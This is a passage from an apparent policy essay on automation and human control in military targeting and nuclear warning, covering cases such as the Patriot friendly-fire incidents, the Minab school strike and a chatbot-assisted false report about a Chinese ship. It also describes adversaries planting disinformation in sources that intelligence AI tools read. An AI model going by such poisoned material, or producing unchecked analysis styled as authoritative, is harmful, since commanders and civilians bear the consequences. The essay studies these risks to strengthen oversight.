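On 2 April, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 after its equipment showed a ballistic missile that didn't exist. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them, but the system was in automatic mode and fired. An analyst who rates a step's level of automation should therefore check which modes the equipment has and whether the crew always know which one is on.

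The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. It found that the operating procedure was largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. That would make sense in a heavy missile attack, but it was a poor match for a war in which friendly aircraft filled the sky. The board counted nine Iraqi ballistic missile attacks, against about 41,000 coalition flights and some 60 Patriot units. It estimated that the units had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft. Even a tiny error rate matters with numbers like these:

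$$2{,}000{,}000\ \text{observations} \times \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} = 2\ \text{errors}$$

These round numbers are illustrative, but the result is close to what happened. Patriot engaged all nine missiles, so the two friendly aircraft made up 18% of its 11 targets. A classifier can identify almost every object correctly and still be wrong in a large share of the cases where somebody fires.

The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, which would require new software, displays and training. I think it was right to recommend more than telling crews to be sceptical, because the crew that shot down the Tornado did check for a friendly signal.

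### A warning that reached the wrong person

The US Navy repeated this kind of mistake in the Red Sea on 22 December 2024. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, which draws on the Navy's investigation, recounts that people aboard the cruiser Gettysburg mistook a refuelling jet for a Houthi anti-ship missile, like others the Yemeni group had been firing. The jet's crew didn't know this as they watched a missile turn towards them.

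The error was again one of analysis. People and machines both help identify aircraft on a cruiser, so this case is weaker evidence about automation than Patriot, but it is useful for showing how the staff responded. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos*, the carrier group's lawyer was the first on its staff to see that something was seriously wrong, when friendly markings appeared on the supposed missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes.

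By then someone in the room had the correct analysis, but the link between that person and the one who could act on it failed. A command may therefore not benefit from having a sceptic on duty.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American campaign against Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the city of Minab. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, puts the death toll at more than 170, mostly students. The Pentagon had still not released the findings of its investigation when US lawmakers demanded them on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The account below therefore relies on journalists' sources and is less certain than the findings on Patriot.

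The best-supported claims are that the United States carried out the strike and that it used old data. Two people familiar with the matter cited outdated targeting data to Reuters (2026). The New York Times reported the same day that a preliminary military investigation had reached a similar conclusion. In a Washington Post story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), a US official and another informed source confirmed that the early findings pointed to the US military. Officers at US Central Command had reportedly created the coordinates from data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency.

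The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarizes a Los Angeles Times account of how the data went out of date. US intelligence had once classified the building as an Iranian naval facility. In 2019 an analyst noticed changes there and flagged them in a digital tool, but the tool wasn't linked to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the entry. The database, which dates from the 1980s, still depends heavily on manual input, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

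AI's role is much less clear. Senior officials have said that the Pentagon used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software, to identify priority targets in the campaign and help choose weapons. The Decoder adds that Anthropic's Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. None of this establishes that the school was among them, or that any model classified it as a military site. Futurism relays a New York Times report that investigators were asking whether AI or other data processing was to blame, and that officials called the strike "human error" either way. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who agree with the officials. Anonymous officials may want to protect a programme they depend on, but the unlinked database explains the mistake without AI, so their account is more likely on present evidence.

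If AI did contribute, it plausibly did so when officers checked the intelligence. Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, explains that when the Defense Intelligence Agency's information is old, officers are expected to compare it with material from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplies satellite imagery and uses Maven. They apparently didn't do this well enough, which reports blamed on the fast pace of the campaign's opening phase.

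So the known faults were in the data and the checking. Applying the four-stage model here takes some care, because the label "naval facility" began as somebody's analysis and, after enough years in a database, became raw data for the next analyst. Software that ranked targets from that database could have put a school on the list even if it worked perfectly.

The evidence against the label was not hard to find. Semafor notes that public information placed a school at the site, and that satellite pictures showed new walls and a separate entrance. But a reviewer with only the old pictures would have had little reason to doubt the target. US doctrine includes an optional check of the intelligence behind a target, called target vetting, but it is unclear whether anyone requested it for this target. Shanahan, who once led the project that produced Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command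 has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) concludes that using outdated intelligence was a failure to take all feasible precautions.

Even if AI wasn't used on this target, it could have made the target harder to check by giving reviewers more suggestions to handle. Suppose a proper review takes one hour. Then 1,000 suggestions need 1,000 hours, or 125 people working an eight-hour shift, though planners had probably prepared many of the first day's targets well in advance. A command that buys software to suggest targets faster, but doesn't hire more reviewers, is choosing to review each one less. According to The Decoder, The Wall Street Journal warned that the military had underfunded human review of lethal decisions.

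Some targeting experts draw the opposite lesson and want more automation. Software could compare each entry with a public map and flag any labeled as a school. This seems a good use of automation because it prompts reviewers to look again but leaves them to decide the target's status.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

The evidence that the AI made an error is much stronger in the next case. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a report circulated across the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. CNN revealed this on 18 September 2026 in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

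Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) summarizes CNN's account of the incident. An analyst at Special Operations Command gave intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest to a chatbot, which combined public sources with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report and sent it out. CNN couldn't establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

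Accounts differ on how much the chatbot concluded. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that it identified the cargo as nuclear weapons components. CNN's own sentence, reproduced in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), says only that the chatbot misidentified the material. On that wording, the analyst might have made the link to a weapons programme. Both versions place the error in the analysis stage, but they divide the blame differently between the chatbot and the analyst.

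Four sources told CNN that the military planned to intercept the ship. Two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said aircraft were already in the air. Just before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report, found that AI had helped produce it, and discovered the mistake. CNN's accounts don't name these officials. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific, where the original cargo information came from, didn't answer CNN's questions, so the military has neither confirmed nor disputed the story in public.

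One source said the report "almost started a war". That is possible, but it is one person's judgement, and Washington and Beijing would have had to make several more decisions before a war began. But the boarding nearly happened, and it would have been a grave step.

The analyst's second use of AI, for formatting, may be as instructive as the first, though few people would think of such seemingly clerical work as a risky stage to automate. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, points out that the familiar format apparently made a flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. A pasted chatbot answer would probably have prompted somebody to ask where it came from.

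It is hard to know how reassuring the late discovery is. According to CNN, the military and the intelligence agencies have no single standard for verifying AI-generated material, and The Maritime Executive reports that comparable errors had happened before. A required check may have caught this error, but it is equally possible that someone caught it only because they felt uneasy, which a command can't rely on next time.

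### Time, second sources and doubt

| Case | Where the error began | Time to catch it | Second source | Who could doubt it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | Acquisition and analysis | About a minute | No friendly signal, and a poor picture of air traffic | A crew trained to trust the software |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | Analysis | Minutes | Friendly markings on the carrier group's displays | A lawyer, among others |
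| Minab, 2026 | Old stored data | Years | The 2019 note, newer images and public information | Reviewers with old pictures |
| Chinese ship, 2026 | Analysis | Enough to recheck | The intelligence behind the report | Officials who reopened it |

Lack of time explains the Tornado case fairly well, but not Minab, where the correction had existed since 2019. The military had more time there than in any other case and got the worst result. Extra time only helps if someone has a reason to use it, and nobody does when the target looks ordinary.

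A second source existed in three of the four cases. It prevented harm only in the ship case, where officials checked the material the report was based on. The mistake about the ship was also the easiest to fix, because a cargo vessel moves slowly and the navy could have boarded it the next day. Unlike the crew in the Tornado case, a commander who doubted the report about the ship lost little by waiting.

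### What carries over to nuclear warning

Nuclear warning has more safeguards against error than any of these operations. One analyst with a chatbot can't issue a missile warning. Dedicated sensors supply the data, and several command posts confer before a warning reaches a president. Their staff can also focus on one event, whereas reviewers in the Iran campaign had to divide their attention among thousands of targets.

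Dedicated sensors are not enough. Patriot had a dedicated radar and a precise track of the Tornado, but it misclassified the aircraft because of criteria that engineers had written long before. Nuclear warning software also classifies objects by criteria set in advance, so it still needs an independent second sensor.

The problem with standard reports also applies to nuclear warning. An attack characterization always arrives in an official form from an official source, so officers would not be able to tell a sound one from a bad one by its appearance. In 1979, as with the Chinese ship, aircraft took off before anyone had finished checking. A false intelligence report of this kind could also influence how officers interpret a later missile warning, even if no nuclear system ever handled the report.

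A Patriot crew has a stronger reason to act quickly than leaders deciding whether to launch nuclear missiles. A crew that shoots down a real incoming missile saves its own life, so firing quickly makes sense if the classification is right. Launching nuclear missiles on warning only keeps the ones in silos from being destroyed and doesn't stop the incoming warheads, which is a much weaker reason to act on a doubtful warning.

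Nuclear warning crews have less experience to learn from than Patriot crews. Patriot faced nine real missiles in a few weeks, so investigators could compare its successes with its mistakes. There has been no real nuclear attack to compare with the false alarms. The Patriot crews also expected missiles, because Iraq had been firing them at Kuwait for days, and a nuclear warning crew would expect an attack in much the same way during a grave crisis.

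## Adapting the model to a command spread over many organizations

The four-stage model assumes that one operator or team does one task in stages that run roughly in order, so it suits a driver with cruise control and, fairly well, a Patriot crew. In the account by Parasuraman and colleagues, the same person perceives, judges and chooses, and can remember what the evidence looked like. In nuclear command, different organizations carry out these steps. They work at the same time, and some of them also use the same information for other jobs.

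### From the ground station to the Pentagon

Suppose infrared satellites detect a missile launch. According to the 2011 Strategic Command instruction that Hayes analyses, the satellites' control station at Buckley in Colorado reports it to warning centres at NORAD and Strategic Command, and to regional commanders, the missile defence system and allies. A warning team then correlates the reports and passes its findings to NORAD's commander, Strategic Command, the National Military Command Center and a Canadian command centre.

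Each of these organizations goes through all four stages, as this simplified table shows.

| Organization | Acquisition | Analysis | Selection | Implementation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite ground station | Receives infrared data | Identifies the event and its type | Whether the event meets the criteria for a report | Releases the report |
| NORAD | Receives reports from satellites and radars | Correlates them and estimates the target | Which confidence rating to give | Warns the US and Canadian governments |
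| Strategic Command | Receives NORAD's assessment and some sensor data | Judges the danger to its forces | Which options to present, and whether to raise readiness | Alerts its forces and briefs the president |
| National Military Command Center | Receives the other centres' assessments | Compares them | Which conference to call, and whom to include | Convenes the call and later sends any launch order |

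Each organization's selections become the next one's data. When the ground station releases a report, somebody has already decided what is worth reporting, either at the console or years earlier when setting the criteria, and NORAD sees only the report. An analyst who rates selection as fully manual because the president chooses the response overlooks several earlier selections, and software could make any of them.

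The division of labour also depends on the analysis itself, because the predicted impact point helps determine which commander assesses an event. NORAD's commander assesses only attacks on North America. Regional commanders report on attacks against US forces and allies in their areas, and Strategic Command assesses attacks on American spacecraft. A wrong prediction can therefore give the job to the wrong commander.

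The team can also change. Strategic Command takes over an assessment if the responsible command can't make one. If the national Missile Warning Center can't join the first call about a regional launch, the unit that detected the missile runs the call. Under the instruction, callers should expect some participants not to answer, particularly during real events, because they may have more urgent things to do. The caller says "Nothing Heard" and moves on to the next name. A table that assigns each step to one organization therefore shows the normal arrangement, and several of its entries could change in a crisis.

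### Two standards of warning

The same satellites provide warnings to people with different needs. Theatre warning covers regional missiles, which may land within minutes, so commanders have adopted a policy of "assured" warning. They want reports as fast as possible, even if more of them are false. Strategic warning, which informs decisions about nuclear war, must be "unambiguous", with "little room for error".

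Both standards are reasonable, because the costs differ. Let *F* be the cost of a false report and *M* the cost of missing a real threat. If *p* is the probability that the threat is real, reporting it is worthwhile when

$$p > \frac{F}{F + M}$$

If a false theatre report sends soldiers to their shelters for nothing, and a missed missile does 99 times as much harm, the threshold for reporting is a 1% chance that the threat is real. If a false strategic warning is as harmful as a missed one, the threshold is 50%. An event with a 10% chance of being a real threat should therefore produce a theatre report but not a strategic warning. Someone who works to the 50% standard may misread the theatre report if they don't know which threshold it passed.

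The two warning systems are officially separate, but they share components. In 2011 the Buckley station released theatre data over one network and strategic data over another. Tactical ground stations in Germany, Qatar, South Korea and Japan also took data directly from the satellites and could put warnings straight onto Link 16, the network that US and allied forces use to exchange tactical data.

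A regional event can cross into strategic warning through a fault in a satellite or at Buckley, which would affect both systems. A crew can also misclassify the event, and the instruction's list of expected errors includes reporting a theatre missile as a different class of early-warning event, or the reverse. People can also pass an error from regional to strategic warning, because the Missile Warning Center's staff, who are supposed to correct false reports, hear the first voice report at the same time as the regional users.

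Sometimes it is unclear at first whether a missile is a threat. North Korea launched one at about 7:30 a.m. local time on 11 January 2022 (2:30 p.m. on 10 January in California). Lillis, Starr and Liebermann reported for CNN that the first readings suggested a threat to the Aleutian Islands or the Californian coast. NORAD and US Northern Command, which defends the American homeland, dismissed those readings within minutes.

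By then the readings had apparently affected air traffic control. Air Force Times' *Did the military prepare to shoot down a North Korean missile* (2022) relays The War Zone's account of air traffic messages from that afternoon. Controllers had orders by 2:32 p.m. at the latest to hold departures at Anchorage, Seattle, Oakland and Los Angeles. Sixteen minutes later, NORAD advised that the missile had come down off Japan.

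NORAD gave a calmer account. ABC30's *US grounded some planes on West Coast as 'precaution'* quotes a spokeswoman who said the normal sequence had taken place and NORAD had assessed the launch as no threat to the continental United States. She added that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) keeps a liaison officer in NORAD's operations centre. The accounts are compatible if the first readings reached the FAA before NORAD finished its assessment. In that case, the FAA completed all four of its stages and grounded aircraft while NORAD was still on its second.

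Briefly delaying some flights is acceptable as a precaution, but the episode shows how quickly an early reading can spread beyond the organization that is still checking it. If the recipient had been a bomber base, other countries could have seen the response.

Hayes thinks this kind of spread has become more likely. In the 1980s, he writes, specialists took some comfort from the loose links between regional commands, because an error in one region would probably die out before it reached the others. He fears that today's centralized system could pass on and amplify a regional event within seconds or minutes. The 2022 launch supports his point about speed, but in that case NORAD's separate assessment stopped the error. He infers his broader conclusion from one partly redacted document, and nobody outside the government knows how many events the system dismisses each day.

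Missile warning is hardest during regional wars. Crews at Buckley detect between six and 20 missiles on a quiet shift, according to Hayes, while recent wars have involved hundreds in a day. Crews then have more ambiguous tracks to misclassify, and people have better reasons to believe that one is a nuclear attack.

A learned model could make it easier or harder to pass information between organizations. A model that gives every user the label "threat" imposes one threshold on people who need different ones. Each user can apply a suitable threshold if the model instead gives a probability and states what it refers to. A model trained on past theatre reports needs particular care, because those reports reflect the decision to tolerate false alarms.

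### Information from outside the nuclear system

Much of what a president knows in a crisis comes from organizations that have no nuclear role. According to Shanahan, AI could influence a nuclear decision unnoticed through, for example, the image-recognition models in Project Maven or language models that staff use to define a problem before planning.

If image-recognition software mistook a column of trucks for mobile missile launchers, an intelligence analyst might report that an adversary was dispersing its launchers, and a regional commander might raise the alert. If officers at NORAD had to judge a doubtful missile track hours later, the reported dispersal would make an attack seem more plausible. Every nuclear organization in this example could truthfully say that it had used no AI.

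Shared platforms make such an error harder to contain. In *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, Croxton (2026) reports that, according to the Pentagon's AI chief, the Maven Smart System has replaced "six, eight, ten" military data analysis systems. One system is easier to learn and maintain than ten, but staff lose the chance to notice when two systems disagree.

The Pentagon is also deliberately making the boundary around nuclear command less distinct. Its plan for Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2) aims to link information and commanders across the armed services. Fujimoto and Benz note that one of the plan's five lines of effort is to integrate NC3 into the wider scheme. Some equipment already serves both nuclear command and other military uses. The upgraded early-warning radars in Greenland, California and Britain have two equally ranked missions, warning of an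 attack on North America and supplying missile tracks to missile defences. A change made to help interceptors could therefore alter the data that warning centres receive.

An adversary could exploit these routes. Shanahan warns that fabricated recordings of leaders, or disinformation written by language models, could manipulate the indicators that intelligence staff watch for signs of war. An attacker who can't break into a nuclear network might find it much easier to plant material in the public sources that an intelligence tool uses.

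### When the other side reacts

A nuclear adversary has its own satellites, analysts and commanders, so what one side does at the implementation stage becomes data for the other. In most uses of the model, the operator's alarm doesn't affect the hazard. Ice, for example, forms on a wing whether or not the pilot is worried.

Responding to a false warning can produce evidence that seems to confirm it. Suppose a faulty warning leads the United States to disperse its bombers. The adversary detects the dispersal and moves its missile launchers out of their garages. American satellites then detect the launchers moving, and an officer takes this as evidence that the original warning was right. The satellites are working properly, but the launchers moved partly because of the false warning, so their movement doesn't confirm it.

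How far such a cycle goes depends on how strongly each side reacts. Let *a* be the number of steps by which the adversary raises its readiness for each American step, and let *b* be the American response to each step by the adversary. If the United States begins by going up one step in error, and *ab* is less than 1, its readiness eventually rises by

$$1 + ab + (ab)^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - ab}$$

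If both sides react at half strength, the total is 1.3 steps. At nine-tenths strength it is 5.3, and if each side fully matches the other, the total grows without limit. Officials don't react this mechanically, and they can stop the cycle by waiting or by calling the other side. Faster analysis on both sides would shorten each round and leave officials less time to stop the cycle.

Hayes describes a slower version, in which each country "tunes" its nuclear command to the behaviour of its adversaries. The United States did this with two nuclear adversaries during the Cold War, and now also has to consider North Korea and conflicts among other nuclear states. He concludes that the fitness of the American system depends partly on its adversaries. For example, a warning program that performed well against last year's Russian exercises may do worse once Russia changes its exercises in response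 to American deployments.

Shanahan argues that the mere perception that a state is putting AI into its nuclear command, or reducing human oversight, could be destabilizing. Rating the automation of each stage in one country's command can't capture this danger, which depends on how automated other countries believe those stages are.

### The dispute over stages and levels

Human-factors researchers have criticized this family of models for reasons unrelated to nuclear weapons. Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, object to dividing work by listing what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at". They argue that asking who does what can't succeed, because automation transforms the work and forces people to adapt. They would rather ask how to make people and machines "get along together".

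Parasuraman and colleagues and their critics agree that automation changes people's work, but disagree about whether a designer can still learn something useful by first assigning functions and levels. For a missile warning, classifying a program as "analysis" helps the designer locate the risk, but it doesn't show that officers have stopped telephoning the radar site because the program seems to have done it for them.

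In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning criticize the evidence. Four experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis used participants who weren't students. With more automation, routine performance was better in one of them, worse in another and no different in two. None of the three that measured awareness found that automation reduced it. In Jamieson and Skraaning's own experiment with licensed nuclear plant operators, awareness improved.

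They also report that practitioners have given up on the levels. Several airlines began with rigidly defined levels of cockpit automation, then dropped them because pilots switch the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features on and off in many combinations. At a workshop on automated oil drilling in 2014, a speaker asked whether anyone in the audience found the levels useful, and nobody said yes.

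The airlines' experience is mainly evidence against rating a whole cockpit on a single scale of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning acknowledge that rating each stage separately solves part of the problem, but they think that adding more scales moves the model towards describing particular cases and away from general predictions. This seems right, but it may be acceptable for nuclear command, because an analyst of one country's warning network needs a good description of that network more than a law that also covers other industries, such as drilling.

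Defenders of the model answered the experimental challenge directly. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, made five objections to the nuclear plant experiment:

- The fault that operators faced was in the plant, where a valve failed to close. The computer that supported them kept working, so the experiment didn't test what happens when automation fails.
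- The test of awareness asked which readings were important, not what the readings currently were.
- Operators' own ratings suggested that more automation left them further out of the loop.
- With eight crews in each condition, the experiment might have missed a real effect.
- There was no measure of routine performance to compare with performance during a failure.

The objection about the valve matters most for nuclear warning, where the main fear is that the analysis is wrong. An experiment in which the support system worked can't show how officers would cope with a false attack characterization. But Wickens and colleagues concede that the shortage of studies with real operators is a weakness, and that the model's relevance to complex workplaces is unresolved. Jamieson and Skraaning replied in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) and kept their sceptical conclusion.

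Others would amend the model. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, argues that simplifying parts of it and elaborating others can meet some of the concerns about its use in design. Kaber (2019), in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, summarizes other proposals from a special journal issue. Among the contributors, Naikar objected that levels of automation record who does a job but not who could do it. This objection applies to a command in which one headquarters may have to take over another's assessment. Lee proposed analysing the whole network of people and machines, because no automated system works independently of the others.

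Kaber suggests using levels of automation when designers are sketching a system's concept, and network analysis during detailed design, testing and operation. A similar approach makes sense for nuclear command. Analysts can use the four stages to sort the functions, but they need another method to describe how the organizations affect each other.

### Rival schemes

The best-known military alternative to the four-stage model is the loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting developed by the US Air Force officer John Boyd. Its steps resemble the four stages, but it describes a contest, so it easily accommodates an adversary who reacts. Orientation also includes people's experience and expectations, which helps explain why they interpret the same radar track differently in a crisis than in calm times.

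Military writers often use the loop to argue that the faster side wins. That advice is dangerous in nuclear warning, because a leader who waits for radar data may avoid a war. The loop also doesn't specify how much of each step a machine performs.

JADC2 uses the shorter scheme "sense, make sense, act". Fujimoto and Benz treat AI as central to "make sense", where it takes in, organizes and analyses information so that a commander can decide faster. The scheme is useful for planning how data should move through a large force, but it has no separate stage for the decision and doesn't distinguish analysis from selection. A program that describes an attack and one that recommends a response could both count as "make sense", although promises of human control apply to them very differently.

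In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues reject levels as the basis for dividing up work. They point out that many apparently different approaches, including function allocation and adjustable autonomy, depend on the same idea of levels. Their alternative, coactive design, begins with interdependence, meaning what people and machines need from each other to do a job together.

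A designer applying this approach to radar confirmation would ask what the operator must see in order to question the software, how the software can display the uncertainty in its output, and whether either can continue if the other fails. Those are better questions than whether the software operates at level 4 or level 5. But the answers are long and specific, which makes it hard to compare two warning systems or write a short rule about them.

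| Scheme | What it follows | Where the decision belongs | Main gap for nuclear command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four stages | One operator's or team's task | In selection | Links between organizations |
| Observe, orient, decide, act | One side in a contest | In "decide" | The machine's share of each step |
| Sense, make sense, act | Information moving through a force | No heading of its own | The line between analysis and selection |
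| Coactive design | Joint work by people and machines | Depends on the job | A simple way to compare systems |

The four stages are worth keeping because they separate describing an attack from choosing a response, but they have no way to represent connections.

### Redrawing the command as a network

An analyst can adapt the model by drawing each organization as a node that contains all four stages. The analyst draws an arrow from each node's output to the next node's input and labels it with what is passed along (raw data, a report, a rating or an order) and how long that takes. The analyst then traces every report back to its original sensor and marks each place where two paths use the same data source or the same model.

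In *Single points of failure in military AI command*, Torges (2026) uses a similar picture to study orders. In a human army, officers at each node can question, delay or refuse an order, so a corrupt order doesn't automatically reach the whole force. Obedient machines would remove that protection. Torges argues for containment, which means limiting how much of the force any one node can reach and avoiding vulnerabilities that many nodes share. Warnings travel in the opposite direction, from the sensors up to the president, but the same reasoning applies, because an officer who can doubt a report protects everyone further along the path from a false one.

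The Buckley ground station, a tactical ground station in Japan and an early-warning radar might all report the same missile. A program merges the three reports for NORAD's commander, who sees three sources in agreement.

| Report | Sensor | First processing | Merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buckley | Infrared satellites | Buckley's software | Shared program |
| Station in Japan | The same satellites | The station's own software | Shared program |
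| Radar | Radar | The radar's software | Shared program |

The station in Japan processes the satellite data itself, so it protects against a fault in Buckley's software but not against errors in the satellites. The radar protects against satellite errors, but only until its data reach the merging program. The satellites count as one source here because they could share a design fault. This is deliberately strict, since the instruction rates an area as fully covered only when two satellites can see it from different angles.

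A result in graph theory, Menger's theorem, gives a way to count the independent paths in such a network. The largest number of paths that have no component in common equals the smallest number of components whose failure would affect every path:

$$\text{independent paths} = \text{smallest set of failures that touches every path}$$

The event and the commander don't count as components, because every path must include them. The example has three reports but only one independent path, since a fault in the merging program could corrupt all three.

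| Network | Reports | Independent paths | Failures that could corrupt every report |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reports go through the merging program | 3 | 1 | The merging program |
| The radar operator also reports by voice | 4 | 2 | The satellites and the radar |
| The crew in Japan also reports by voice | 5 | 2 | The satellites and the radar |
| One learned model interprets the data at all three sites | 5 | 1 | The model |

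The radar operator's call doubles the number of independent paths. The extra call from Japan helps if the merging program fails, but it adds no independent path because it relies on the same satellites. In the last row, the command keeps all its sensors and telephone lines, but a single fault could again corrupt every report. Rating each site's automation would not reveal this, because a site could have the same level whether or not the other two used the same model.

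Some of the necessary connections already exist. Warning staff talk to the sensor sites, and the 2011 instruction sets out standard formats for passing data by voice when the data lines or the computers at Cheyenne Mountain are down. A computer that is running normally but showing a false attack wouldn't trigger that backup. The analyst would see from the drawing that the voice path is just as valuable in that case.

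When two components are partly dependent, such as two models trained on the same simulated attacks, the analyst should mark this differently, for example with a dashed line. The theorem treats components as either shared or separate, so two such models would count as independent. The analyst should therefore treat the number of independent components as an upper limit until tests show how often the models fail together.

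The network can also include things the original model left out. An intelligence platform such as Maven becomes a node, with an arrow to every assessment that uses its results. An adversary becomes a node whose inputs include American alerts and whose outputs include the movements that American satellites detect. Evidence from after a change in US readiness should be marked, because it may show a reaction to that change. Theatre reports should be labelled with the standard they were made to, so that a strategic warning officer doesn't mistake a fast report for a confirmed one.

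Drawing every connection in NC3 would be impractical. Its 250 or more components allow for over 62,000 possible one-way connections, before counting any outside system. Most of those connections don't exist, but someone would have to establish which ones do. Analysts would do better to start from a single judgement, such as NORAD's confidence rating, and trace its inputs back until each path reaches a sensor or a person who saw something directly. Shanahan has called for studies that map AI's possible influences in this way, from the most likely to the most dangerous.

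Finding someone with the authority to draw the map may be harder than drawing it. The Strategic Command office that strictly controls the design and procedures of the missile-warning network could probably trace the paths inside that network. But it would also need contractors' training data and model histories, and it doesn't control the intelligence platforms whose results reach the same conference. It would have to rely on estimates for the adversary's node. Hayes proposes that nuclear states share their warning procedures, which would at least let each side see which of its own actions the other treats as a sign of attack.

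## Setting human control at each stage

Most government promises about human control of nuclear weapons concern the last two stages, choosing a response and carrying it out. Human control over sensing and analysis depends on a few words in a 2022 text, a UN resolution that no nuclear state supported, and whatever safeguards each command adopts.

### What governments have promised

The 2022 paper by Britain, France and the United States goes further than any other text that nuclear states have accepted. The three governments promised to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. A missile warning informs such a decision, so the promise extends to the first two stages. The word "critical" weakens the promise, because each government decides for itself which actions are critical. Shanahan notes that a draft of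 the US State Department's declaration on responsible military use of AI contained almost the same recommendation, but the published version doesn't mention nuclear weapons.

The statement by Biden and Xi in November 2024 covers only "the decision to use nuclear weapons", which is the selection stage. Congress concentrated on the implementation stage. The defence authorization act for fiscal year 2025 made it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the checking of orders and the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision.

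The broadest text is the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), or resolution 80/23. It demands "human control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications systems, whether or not they contain AI. This demand covers all four stages. The resolution also urges nuclear states to publish policies under which these systems would not "autonomously initiate decisions" on using nuclear weapons. It is not legally binding.

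The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations lists the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic and six nuclear states: Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. The other three nuclear states, China, India and Pakistan, abstained. Mennesson and Harjani (2026) summarize the nuclear states' reasons in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*. Russia thought that the nuclear states should discuss the subject among themselves first. Britain, France and the United States objected that the text ignored AI's potential benefits for nuclear command, and China's reasoning was similar. Pakistan complained that the resolution left out risks beyond nuclear command systems. This criticism is fair, because intelligence software outside those systems can also shape a warning.

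The Western objection is accurate but limited. The resolution does mention benefits of AI, but only for disarmament, such as helping to verify it.

Diplomacy in 2026 added little about nuclear command. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, reports that the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty failed to agree on an outcome document, even after its chair cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles. When Xi visited Washington in September, China and the United States agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists both agreements but nothing on AI in nuclear command. Lonergan (2026) reports in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that the Chinese government's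 account of the meeting affirmed that AI "must be kept under human control".

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". A nuclear launch is a major military action, but a missile warning probably isn't. Bessent also said that humans should be "involved" in any military decision AI makes. This is a weaker requirement than control, because an officer with ten seconds to veto a machine's choice is involved in it but has little control over it. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

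| Text | What it promises | Stages covered | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, France and the United States, 2022 | Human control and involvement for actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions | All four, if the government considers the action critical | Joint statement of policy |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Selection | Leaders' statement |
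| US defence authorization act for 2025 | AI should not compromise safeguards such as positive human action | Mostly implementation | Statement of policy in law |
| UN resolution 80/23, December 2025 | "Human control and oversight" over nuclear command systems | All four, within those systems | Not binding, and no nuclear state voted for it |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference, 2026 | Nothing agreed | None | No outcome document |
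| Trump and Xi, September 2026 | A dialogue and an incident channel; in China's account, AI "under human control" | None named | No enforcement or verification |
| Trump and Xi, November 2026 | No autonomous AI for "major military actions" | Selection and implementation | Known from Bessent's account |

Suppose software combines satellite and radar data and shows the president a 95% probability of attack that no officer has checked. The Biden–Xi statement allows this as long as the president makes the decision to use nuclear weapons. The November 2026 understanding seems to allow it too, since a warning is not a military action. The 2022 paper would require human involvement if the government counted the warning as critical. The UN resolution would require human control of the software, but Mennesson and Harjani point out that states still have to settle what counts as control and oversight.

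The gap matters because the US military says it already uses AI for analysis. In the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), Kimball quotes a March 2026 statement by the head of Strategic Command that AI and machine learning are "now integral" to the command's mission and help analyse and interpret vast streams of data.

### Acquisition

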